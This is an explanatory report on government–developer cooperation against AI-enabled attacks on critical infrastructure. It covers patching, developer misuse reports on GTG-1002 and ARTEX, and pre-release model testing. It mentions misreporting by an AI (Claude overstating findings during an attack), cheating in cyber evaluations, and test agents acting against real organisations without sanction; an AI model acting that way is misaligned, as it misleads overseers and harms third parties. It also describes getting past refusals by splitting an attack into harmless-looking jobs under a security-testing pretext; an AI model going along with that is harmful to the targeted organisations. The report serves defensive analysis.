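# How Governments and AI Developers Work Together to Protect Critical Infrastructure from AI-Enabled Cyberattacks

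## Who protects critical infrastructure, and what AI changes

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety, the economy or national security, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals, banks and telecoms networks. Criminals and foreign states have attacked the computers behind these systems for years. The newer worry is frontier AI, the most capable general models, which can now find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. The companies that train these models (frontier developers), such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, often know what a new model can do before anyone else does. Governments have classified intelligence about attackers and legal powers that no company has, but most cannot build such a model. Neither governments nor developers operate the infrastructure itself. Since November 2025, they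 have tried several ways of working together, mostly in the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

### The operators and the agencies around them

Private companies own much of America's critical infrastructure, and towns and other local bodies run many of the water systems. Federal policy sorts all of it into 16 sectors, including energy, finance, health care, communications and water. Under the American model, the company or public body that runs a system, called its operator, is ultimately responsible for protecting it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The federal government mostly coordinates, advises and offers free services. It regulates some industries closely, especially nuclear power, and it imposed security rules on pipelines after a ransomware attack stopped the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The Government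 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), and 80 of them required the same kind of report as at least one other.

Efforts to improve cybersecurity in the water sector are voluntary. The United States has over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) testimony to a House subcommittee in May. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads on their security, but wastewater plants and some drinking water systems are not required to assess their cyber risk. The EPA told the GAO that federal water law gives it only limited authority to change this.

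An operator that wants help can turn to several bodies:

- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, coordinates the federal effort across all 16 sectors. It scans operators' networks for weaknesses free of charge, sends advisers, and funds the public catalogue of known software flaws. Its binding directives reach federal agencies only. If it finds an exposed industrial system on the internet and cannot tell whose it is, it can subpoena the internet provider for the customer's name.
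- Sector agencies each look after an industry they know: the Department of Energy for power, the Treasury for banks, Health and Human Services for hospitals, the EPA for water. The FBI leads criminal and counterintelligence investigations in every sector, as GAO auditors set out in an earlier review.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) does signals intelligence and defends national security systems. Since an executive order of June 2026 it has also had a part in classified testing of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, as CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes.
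- Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are membership bodies through which the organisations of one sector exchange threat data. Their national council had 24 members in July 2025. They run operations centres and exercises, and they pass on what a busy utility manager would otherwise miss: WaterISAC's *GAO Report* (2026), for instance, condensed Hinchman's testimony for water utilities a week after he gave it.

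Some of these arrangements have weakened. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework under which companies and officials had confidentially discussed weaknesses since 2006. Early in 2026 the press reported that a replacement was coming. The administration also cancelled funding that made up half of the remaining 2025 budget of the ISAC for state and local governments. Hinchman noted that for 2027 the department requested about 65% less for CISA's work with operators and sector agencies. Geller (2026) reported in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that some operators have lost faith in federal help. In February JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others founded their own alliance. A town waterworks has no equivalent to this option for very large companies.

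### From a flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Getting from a vulnerability to a patch takes five steps, and AI affects some of them much more than others.

Imagine a water utility that serves 4,000 people. Its only technician uses a remote-access program to check tank levels and start pumps from home. Because of a flaw in the program, a stranger can log in without a password by sending a malformed login request.

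**Discovery.** Finding a software flaw used to take scarce and expensive skill, and few people who had that skill, honest or criminal, used it on the software that small utilities run. Models have made the search much cheaper, and their measured ability is still rising. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee that Google had caught criminals who used a model to find a flaw unknown to the software's maker and to build an attack on it (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Google and the maker fixed the flaw before the criminals could use it widely. It was the only confirmed case of its kind that her group had seen by June, though she assumed there were others.

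Defenders have gained more visibly, though not everywhere. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, told the same hearing that Mozilla had found 22 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with one Anthropic model, then fixed 271 that it credited to the next, Claude Mythos. How much a model finds evidently depends a lot on the code, since the maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of open-source software, found one new vulnerability with Mythos.

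The imagined utility has a particular reason to worry about vulnerabilities becoming easier to find. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI companies, argued at that hearing that small operators in water, energy, health care and local government are the most exposed. Skilled attackers may not have thought these operators worth the effort, but that may change if software does most of the work of an attack.

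**Validation.** Someone has to show that an attacker can trigger a reported flaw, in which versions, and with what result. A model that can write a working attack can show this quickly, but that attack could also be used against real systems. Ranking flaws matters as much as proving them, because a security team that receives an unsorted list of thousands soon suffers what Joyce called "patch fatigue". A flaw that no outsider can reach can usually wait. In the example, the technician is the one who knows whether the login page is open to the internet.

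An honest person who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. AI increases the number of reports but not the number of people available to read them. Of more than 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos, makers had fixed 6% by 22 May 2026, according to Cable's written testimony. The figure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, since Anthropic had announced the model only in April and many of the reports must have been recent. Cable took the figure as proof that patching alone will never catch up and that the industry has to write code without these flaws. That may well be right for new code, but it does little to protect programs that utilities bought years ago.

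**Patch.** The maker writes a fix, tests it and publishes it with a notice to customers. Models can draft fixes too, although CSIS found that the best results for AI repair still come from controlled or pilot settings. The notice and the changed code also show attackers where the flaw is, so publication puts the utility in more danger until it installs the patch. Joyce reported that attackers already use AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before anyone can patch them.

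**Installation.** The technician has to hear about the patch, work out whether his version needs it, pick an hour when he can run the pumps by hand, install it and check that everything still works. He should then look for signs of an earlier break-in. "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor," CISA warned in June, as quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). AI has so far changed this step the least, because a model can explain the notice to him but does not give him more hours at the pumping station.

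### How far installation lags behind attack

The usual figures on this race come from companies that sell security or risk products, and they measure different things. The most recent figure for attackers, reported in October, comes from the security company Rapid7, which found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Another company, Flashpoint, put the average time from disclosure to exploitation at 745 days in 2020 and 44 days in 2025, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Both can be true, because a few old flaws exploited long after disclosure will raise the average considerably. Most of the drop Flashpoint reported came before the AI models of 2026, so AI is very unlikely to be the whole cause.

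Even CISA officials rely on a private source, Verizon's annual breach report, for data on how defenders patch flaws. According to a passage quoted by the news site CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days. The two medians differ by a factor of two, so neither should be relied on heavily. By either estimate, organisations take weeks or months to fix flaws that attackers can often exploit within days. These figures cover organisations in general, and waterworks probably do worse.

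In May, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave" as AI exposes old weaknesses, according to Federal News Network's *Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026). The opinion article blames slow federal patching more on chains of approval than on budgets or staff.

In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and leave the rest for later. The shortest deadline is three days. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into that group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Before the directive came out, Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's vulnerability response, said that agencies did better with somewhat longer deadlines because very short ones overwhelm IT teams and disrupt their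 priorities (Smith, 2026, *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*). The directive appears to partly address this concern by keeping the three-day group small. The more important limit for infrastructure is that CISA has no legal power to make operators follow the directive. It "strongly encouraged" them to do so, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association.

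### Why industrial equipment waits longest

Operational technology means the computers that control valves, pumps and switches. An office laptop can restart overnight without disrupting anyone, but restarting a pump controller may interrupt the water supply, so someone has to plan the restart and stand by to run the station manually. After an Iran-affiliated group hacked a Pennsylvania water system in November 2023, workers had to make an unplanned switch to manual operation.

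The age of these systems makes them harder to protect. Engineers designed many of them before anyone expected attacks over the internet, and utilities have since connected them to it so that staff can remotely control pumps and tanks that are miles apart. Hinchman cites a water industry task force which found that ageing control equipment is often incompatible with modern security methods, and that replacing it takes capital that smaller utilities may not have. Smaller utilities are also short of skilled staff, and they need the same money to comply with clean water rules. CSIS adds that old industrial systems will need some custom fixes, which are expensive.

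These systems also have weaknesses that a faster supply of patches would not fix. CISA's regional staff told the GAO that water utilities often neglect basics such as changing default passwords. In December 2025, attackers got into Poland's energy grid through internet-facing security devices with reused passwords, then moved on to industrial devices that still had their default passwords, according to TechTarget. They wiped and corrupted equipment until operators could no longer monitor or control it, although renewable plants kept producing power.

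### What each party has, and why it might cooperate

Developers have the models, the computing power to run them at scale, and the usage logs. If someone uses a company's model to probe a waterworks, the company may be the first to see it, but it usually won't know what the probed machine controls. Governments can add classified intelligence on who the attacker is, the power to compel some disclosures, and the standing to bring rival companies and operators together. But they are short of AI experts. CSIS notes that almost all of the relatively few technical experts on AI work in the private sector. Operators know which device runs which pump, and they bear the consequences of an outage.

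Governments and AI developers have cooperated in three ways. They share information about attacks, flaws and what models can do, and government bodies test models before developers release them to the public. They also support defenders, which can mean providing early access to a strong model, ready-made tools, money or people. An arrangement can combine these forms. For example, Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, combines sharing and support. Testing can warn everyone before a new model makes flaws even easier to find, but only support directly helps the technicians who install the fixes.

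Almost all of this is voluntary, so participation depends on what each party gains and risks. The Congressional Research Service says companies join such partnerships for the government's threat information, analysis they could not do alone, and a chance to talk to officials outside a regulatory setting. Developers may join for the same reasons, or to sell to defenders, or to keep binding rules away. Their concerns are clearer than their motives. Meserole asked the House subcommittee for clear guidance on what rivals may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain what a company has given an agency in confidence.

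Governments want knowledge that they cannot produce themselves, and getting it from AI developers makes them dependent on companies they may one day have to regulate. Governments also have a conflict of interest that they rarely mention in their announcements. As CSIS points out, intelligence agencies have at times kept unknown software flaws secret for their own operations. A developer that reports a flaw to a government therefore may not be sure that the software's maker will be told.

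Operators want warnings and help, but an operator that admits a weakness may have to pay to fix it. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, the OECD found in 2019 that fear of this cost keeps some operators from sharing information, while others benefit from sharing without contributing. A utility with one technician has the more basic problem of finding time for him to read the warnings. Counts of flaws found or reports exchanged are therefore weak evidence that an arrangement protects anyone. Better evidence would be that a utility like this installs patches sooner than it otherwise would have, but that is harder to establish.

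## Developers' reports of AI-run attacks: from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to ARTEX

A developer's usage logs can reveal an attack on a bank or a chemical plant before the victim knows about it. How much this helps depends on how soon the developer notices, whom it tells and what it tells them. The most detailed public example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in September 2025. A year later, attackers were breaking into organisations with ARTEX, a free hacking tool that works with almost any company's model. American developers could probably see only a minority of this activity.

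### What Anthropic noticed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool that lets the Claude model write and run software. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users belonged to a group it labelled GTG-1002 and believed to be working for the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The Associated Press called the operation "modest in scope" in The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*. That seems fair for the number of victims, but not for the kind of organisation attacked.

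Human operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each break-in into small jobs, such as surveying a network or sorting stolen files. The system passed these jobs to several instances of Claude at once. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing a client's defences. Security companies do run such tests, so it is hard to tell from a single request who is asking.

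Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection, so the company caught the campaign after it had begun and, for a few victims, after it had succeeded.

Anthropic reported that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, it said that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. People approved the move from examining a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

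The percentage is less certain than it looks. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation, so it could be a share of time, requests or steps. It probably also leaves out the work of building the system. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a related number. The summary had said that requests peaked at thousands per second, but the attackers had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

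Claude also frequently overstated its findings, and it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Whom it told, and what it left out

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinating with authorities. It also told industry partners. The company named none of these bodies and didn't date any of the notices, so outsiders cannot tell whether a chemical manufacturer, for example, heard within hours or at the end of the ten days. A later notice could give an intruder more time in a company's network. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

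Anthropic said it published the case to help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. It argues that developers should keep releasing models that attackers can misuse in this way because defenders need the same abilities. Its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the data. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in defending Claude, which it sells to security teams.

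The full report contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces that defenders can look for in their own records, such as the internet addresses of an attacker's servers or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Anthropic also did not publish its evidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. Several outside security researchers objected soon after publication. Without indicators, they could neither check the account nor help other organisations search for the same intruder, and some dismissed the report as marketing. Anthropic's note of changes to its summary lists an added link and the corrected speed, but no indicators.

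The omission is partly defensible because GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use, so traces of the tools alone would have set off many false alarms. The addresses of the group's servers would still have been useful. Anthropic may have given them privately to the victims and the authorities, which would have helped only about 30 organisations. A technician at a small waterworks could learn from the public report that such attacks were possible, but could not use it to search for this one or block it.

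Anthropic has continued to publish on misuse, and its report of September 2026 covers more than 30 groups that it tracks.

### What a developer can and cannot see

When an attacker uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can see the account, the prompts and the model's replies. It can also see the model's tool calls, which are instructions to other programs such as a network scanner, and what those programs send back. These records are often enough to identify the target and follow the attack step by step.

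These records can be quite detailed. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, to classify what their users did. The accounts covered all 14 of the catalogue's broad stages, from initial reconnaissance to final damage. Anthropic chose accounts it knew enough about to classify, so the study shows how much a developer can learn in good cases rather than in typical ones.

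The developer sees the victim's network only through what comes back to the model. It cannot see what the attacker does by hand or with another company's model, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could observe only the use of Claude. This limits what a ban can achieve. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to some networks over to other teams. Closing the group's accounts would have ended its use of Claude, but would not have removed anyone already inside a victim's systems. Only the victim can remove those intruders, and someone must first tell it about the intrusion.

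Governments can provide intelligence about the attacker, and their police can seize servers and arrest people. The FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy presents the bureau's mix of law enforcement, intelligence and national security powers as its particular strength. An agency can also combine reports from victims who do not know about each other, and warn thousands of organisations that have no contract with the developer.

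### The channels for passing on a warning

Anthropic did not say which route its warnings took. A few routes already existed, and the government had proposed another.

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI-related security incidents, after officials and AI companies had rehearsed such an incident in two exercises. The playbook listed what companies should report and explained how CISA would use the information, but reporting was voluntary. It dealt mainly with attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model, so it doesn't fit GTG-1002 well, where the attackers used a working AI system against others. Two months later, a related framework for confidential talks between companies and officials ended. Companies that share threat data also depend for legal protection on a 2015 law that keeps expiring.

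The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for threats that involve AI (the AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was to lead it, with help from the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The AI-ISAC would have been well placed to turn a developer's findings into warnings for power companies and hospitals, but sixteen months later it played no visible part in the government's response to ARTEX. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, refers readers to the FBI, the Canadian and British cybersecurity agencies, Google and Microsoft, but does not mention an AI-ISAC. Either the centre was not yet working or it had nothing to offer on the year's most prominent AI-enabled attacks.

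Developers can also warn one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which its members exchange information about flaws in their safeguards, threats to their systems and worrying capabilities of their models. This helps because an attacker whom Anthropic bans can open an account with a competitor the same day. The exchange is private, so outsiders cannot judge how much the members share. The Forum's members are American companies, and the antitrust questions that Meserole raised in Congress apply to what they share.

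Google is unusual in that it both develops frontier models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Its threat reports can therefore draw on evidence from victims' networks as well as on misuse of its own models. For example, Google's investigators had been finding ARTEX in their casework since late August 2026, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. In one instance, they counted 27 actions by the tool in 23 seconds.

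### ARTEX

ARTEX connects a language model to hacking tools. The operator types a target and a goal in ordinary language. The program breaks the goal into tasks and assigns them to several AI agents, which run security tools, read the results and decide what to try next. Anyone could download ARTEX, whereas GTG-1002's operators had to build a similar system themselves.

A developer with the username Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing website GitHub in July 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that the press has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer said that the tool was for authorised security tests, denied responsibility for crimes that others committed with it, and withdrew the code on 8 October. The withdrawal had little effect because copies, modified versions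 and a paid edition stayed in circulation.

Nine days after the withdrawal, a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA began using ARTEX. iTnews reported that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers, and American semiconductor and defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of them. A person still directed the work, giving instructions in Mandarin.

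The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, dates malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August and lists energy, health care, telecommunications and finance among the targeted sectors. Some intruders went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. CrowdStrike thought an individual based in China was probably responsible and did not link the attacks to a state.

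The FBI's notice said that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer environments. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this was the number of environments where attackers tried to sign in, not the number they entered. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress had identified at least 162 compromised environments.

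The FBI's notice was more practical for defenders than Anthropic's report of the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the notice contained indicators of compromise and specific advice, and that the bureau asked organisations to send in what they knew, including traces of the attackers' infrastructure. But the notice came about three months after the first known attacks, and much of it repeated what security companies had already found. The three-hour figure, for example, matches one from Microsoft. The government's main contribution was to gather these findings and share them widely. Police could also make arrests, which companies cannot do. In South Korea, they arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of which involved ARTEX, according to iAfrica.

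CISA issued its own alert two and a half weeks later. By then it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Removing every copy of ARTEX would not stop such attacks, because CISA also named four similar tools, including Cairn, which Google has seen used in break-ins at American aerospace companies.

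According to CISA, the tools use known methods against the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster and against more organisations at once. It therefore recommends familiar measures: taking equipment off the internet where possible, installing the most urgent patches, using stronger logins and keeping good records. These are sensible, but they depend on the same scarce staff time as before. The FBI also found ARTEX particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services. A small utility's remote-access page is a plausible example. ARTEX generates a lot of detectable activity on a network, which should help defenders, but only if someone is watching when the alerts arrive.

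Observers disagree about how skilled the tool's users are. Rohit Nambiar of Google called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled attackers who run other people's tools, and saw no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have tied the tool to China-aligned espionage groups. Both kinds of attacker probably use it, since it is free and saves them labour.

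### The suspected link to the federal breaches

In the autumn of 2026, an unusual number of American agencies disclosed break-ins. Greig lists the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, along with the CIA, the FBI, the federal courts and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The public evidence does not support attributing all of these break-ins to ARTEX.

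On 4 December, the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to breach several agencies' systems, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* carried the Reuters story, with a denial from the Chinese embassy. CISA and the FBI declined to comment. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the report linked ARTEX to suspected intrusions at the Agriculture Department and in the FBI's National Crime Information Center. Hackers had reportedly breached an unclassified CIA system for analysing public sources earlier.

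The FBI's notice of 13 November did not connect ARTEX to any of these agencies or blame China for the breaches. CISA's alert confirms that attackers used tools of this type against federal civilian agencies but does not identify which tool they used against which agency. According to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026), officials had given no public details about who was responsible for the incident at the Treasury's financial crimes unit and had not linked it to the breach at the intelligence agencies. The suspicion about China and ARTEX may turn out to be right for several of the agencies, but for now it rests mostly on officials who spoke to one newspaper.

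### Could any developer have stopped it?

ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects one. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, xAI's Grok and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi as options. Investigators who examined attacker-controlled ARTEX installations found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI explains that these models are capable, relatively cheap and show no visible resistance when the user presents an attack as a security test. GTG-1002's operators had used much the same pretext on Claude. VAPOR PANDA also ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

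This evidence comes partly from attackers' mistakes. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX control panels and was able to read the databases of ten that their owners had set up badly. Careful attackers are less likely to appear in such samples, and they may prefer different models. Still, the FBI and CrowdStrike both point to DeepSeek, so it is reasonable to treat it as the usual choice.

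Who could have seen an attack depends on where the model was running:

| How the attacker reaches the model | Who can see the prompts | What that company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Own account with an American developer | The developer | Ban the account, warn the victim, tell the authorities |
| Stolen access key for an American developer's service | The developer, though the activity appears under an innocent customer's name | Cancel the key and warn the customer as well as the victim |
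| Account with a Chinese developer | That developer | The same in principle, but it has no known arrangement with American agencies |
| Downloaded model on the attacker's own or rented computers | Usually nobody but the attacker | Nothing |

DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so attackers who use them may fall into either of the last two rows. It is unclear from the published accounts how many fall into each. During a single VAPOR PANDA intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is roughly a billion words, although much of it was probably the same material read repeatedly. A company hosting the model would have had a fair chance of noticing such heavy use if it was monitoring usage.

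So DeepSeek could perhaps have stopped part of this activity, but Anthropic or OpenAI could have done little. DeepSeek seems unlikely to cooperate with Washington at present, for example by reporting misuse, because US agencies regard it as a thief. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of extracting knowledge from American models by querying them on a huge scale.

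American developers may still have had evidence of some of these attacks. iAfrica reports that the attacker in the South Korean bank cases combined ARTEX with Claude Code, which would have left records at Anthropic, although this detail needs better confirmation. Amazon leaves decoy computers exposed so that it can watch who attacks them. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, these decoys recorded AI agents, probably run by ARTEX, searching for keys to commercial AI services. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for further searches. In such cases the decoy's owner sees the theft and the developer sees the key in use, so they need to share information to understand the whole attack.

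## Government testing of unreleased models: CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

Developers can learn of misuse from usage logs only once attackers have the model. Testing a model before its release could give governments and operators some warning. The United States does this testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain does it through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Developers take part voluntarily, and neither body has the legal power to block a release.

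### How a test runs

A test begins with an agreement between the developer and the institute. CAISI's agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The developer then gives the testers access to a model that may still be changing. For example, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a newer, noticeably stronger one by May. A result therefore applies to the version the institute tested, which may not be the version customers get.

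The simpler tasks that testers choose are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve hidden text. The harder ones take place on a cyber range, a simulated network of many computers on which the model must carry out a long series of steps in the right order. Testers connect the model to ordinary hacking tools, limit the number of tokens it may process, and leave it to work alone. They repeat each run several times because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. Someone also has to check how the model reached its goal, since UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

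The institute shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to change. The public usually sees only part of the work. UK AISI publishes many of its cyber results with the number of runs and a long list of caveats. CAISI has published some results too, including a joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but NIST did not list the evaluations it counted in its May announcement or report their findings. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model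 broke into a network would help attackers, though the number of runs and the success rate would not help them much.

### Why testers want models without safeguards

Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful requests. A tester whose request is refused learns nothing about what the model can do. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. UK AISI also tests models with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet, as it explained in its *Incident Report* after agents in one of its tests took unsanctioned action against real organisations.

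A test with the safeguards off shows what someone could do with the model after bypassing them or stealing it. Finding out what an ordinary customer can make the product do takes a separate test with the safeguards on, and those results have been mixed. UK AISI's testers found a way past the protections of every system they examined, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, an account of the institute's first trends report in December 2025. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests, had grown from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

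OpenAI has published a comparable figure for cyberattacks. On its own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, but that rate is a poor guide to how often a real attack would succeed. A long break-in needs many requests, and OpenAI monitors accounts as well as single prompts, so an attacker could lose the account halfway. On the other hand, a test made of plainly forbidden requests would not measure how well the model resists GTG-1002's method of splitting an attack into harmless-looking jobs.

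Results from tests without safeguards also matter to operators because attackers can download open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the estimate holds, testing a closed American model without safeguards roughly shows what attackers will be able to run freely about half a year later. That is useful notice for a bank, but short for a water utility that has to put new equipment through a yearly budget. The estimate rests on few models, however, and the gap could widen again.

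### CAISI's agreements and capacity

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and said the government was moving away from regulating in the name of national security. Its work changed little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

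On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five developers, although Tom's Hardware took the announcement to mean that every major American frontier lab now took part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased.

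The announcement summarises the agreements but does not include their text. It leaves open two important terms: how long before release a developer must hand over a model, and whether CAISI may publish a result the developer dislikes. If testers receive a model three days before launch, for example, they can do little more than confirm what the company has already told them.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments. This could be valuable because government testers have information about attackers' methods and sensitive systems that they cannot use at a company's office. The NSA's classified benchmark of cyber capability is separate from these agreements and came a month later under an executive order.

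CAISI also leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of officials from other agencies. Its founding members in November 2024 were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists critical infrastructure among the subjects for joint testing. According to a later note on the page, the taskforce had more than ten member agencies as of May 2026. It is the most obvious way for CAISI's test findings to reach power companies, since the Energy Department and CISA both advise operators. NIST says that officials from across government take part in evaluations and give feedback, but it gives no example of a finding that led to a warning to operators.

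Critics say CAISI has too few people and too little computing power for the number of models it has to assess. This is hard to check from NIST's announcement of the agreements, which gave neither a staff count nor a budget. British experience suggests that people are scarcer than computing power, at least for cyber tests. UK AISI's hardest range took five months to build, with help from an outside security company, while twelve runs on it with the newest OpenAI model would have cost roughly $2,000 at the median price per run. Computing costs rise when testers want to know the most a model can do, because its performance keeps improving as it processes more tokens.

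Governments have difficulty hiring skilled people, and politics has made this harder. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to direct CAISI. The administration pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A tester's ties to a company under test are a reasonable concern, but most people with the right experience have worked for one of these companies. If giving up equity is not enough, the government will have few candidates left. CAISI also has no permanent legal basis. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed by May 2026, so a future commerce secretary could close it or change its purpose again.

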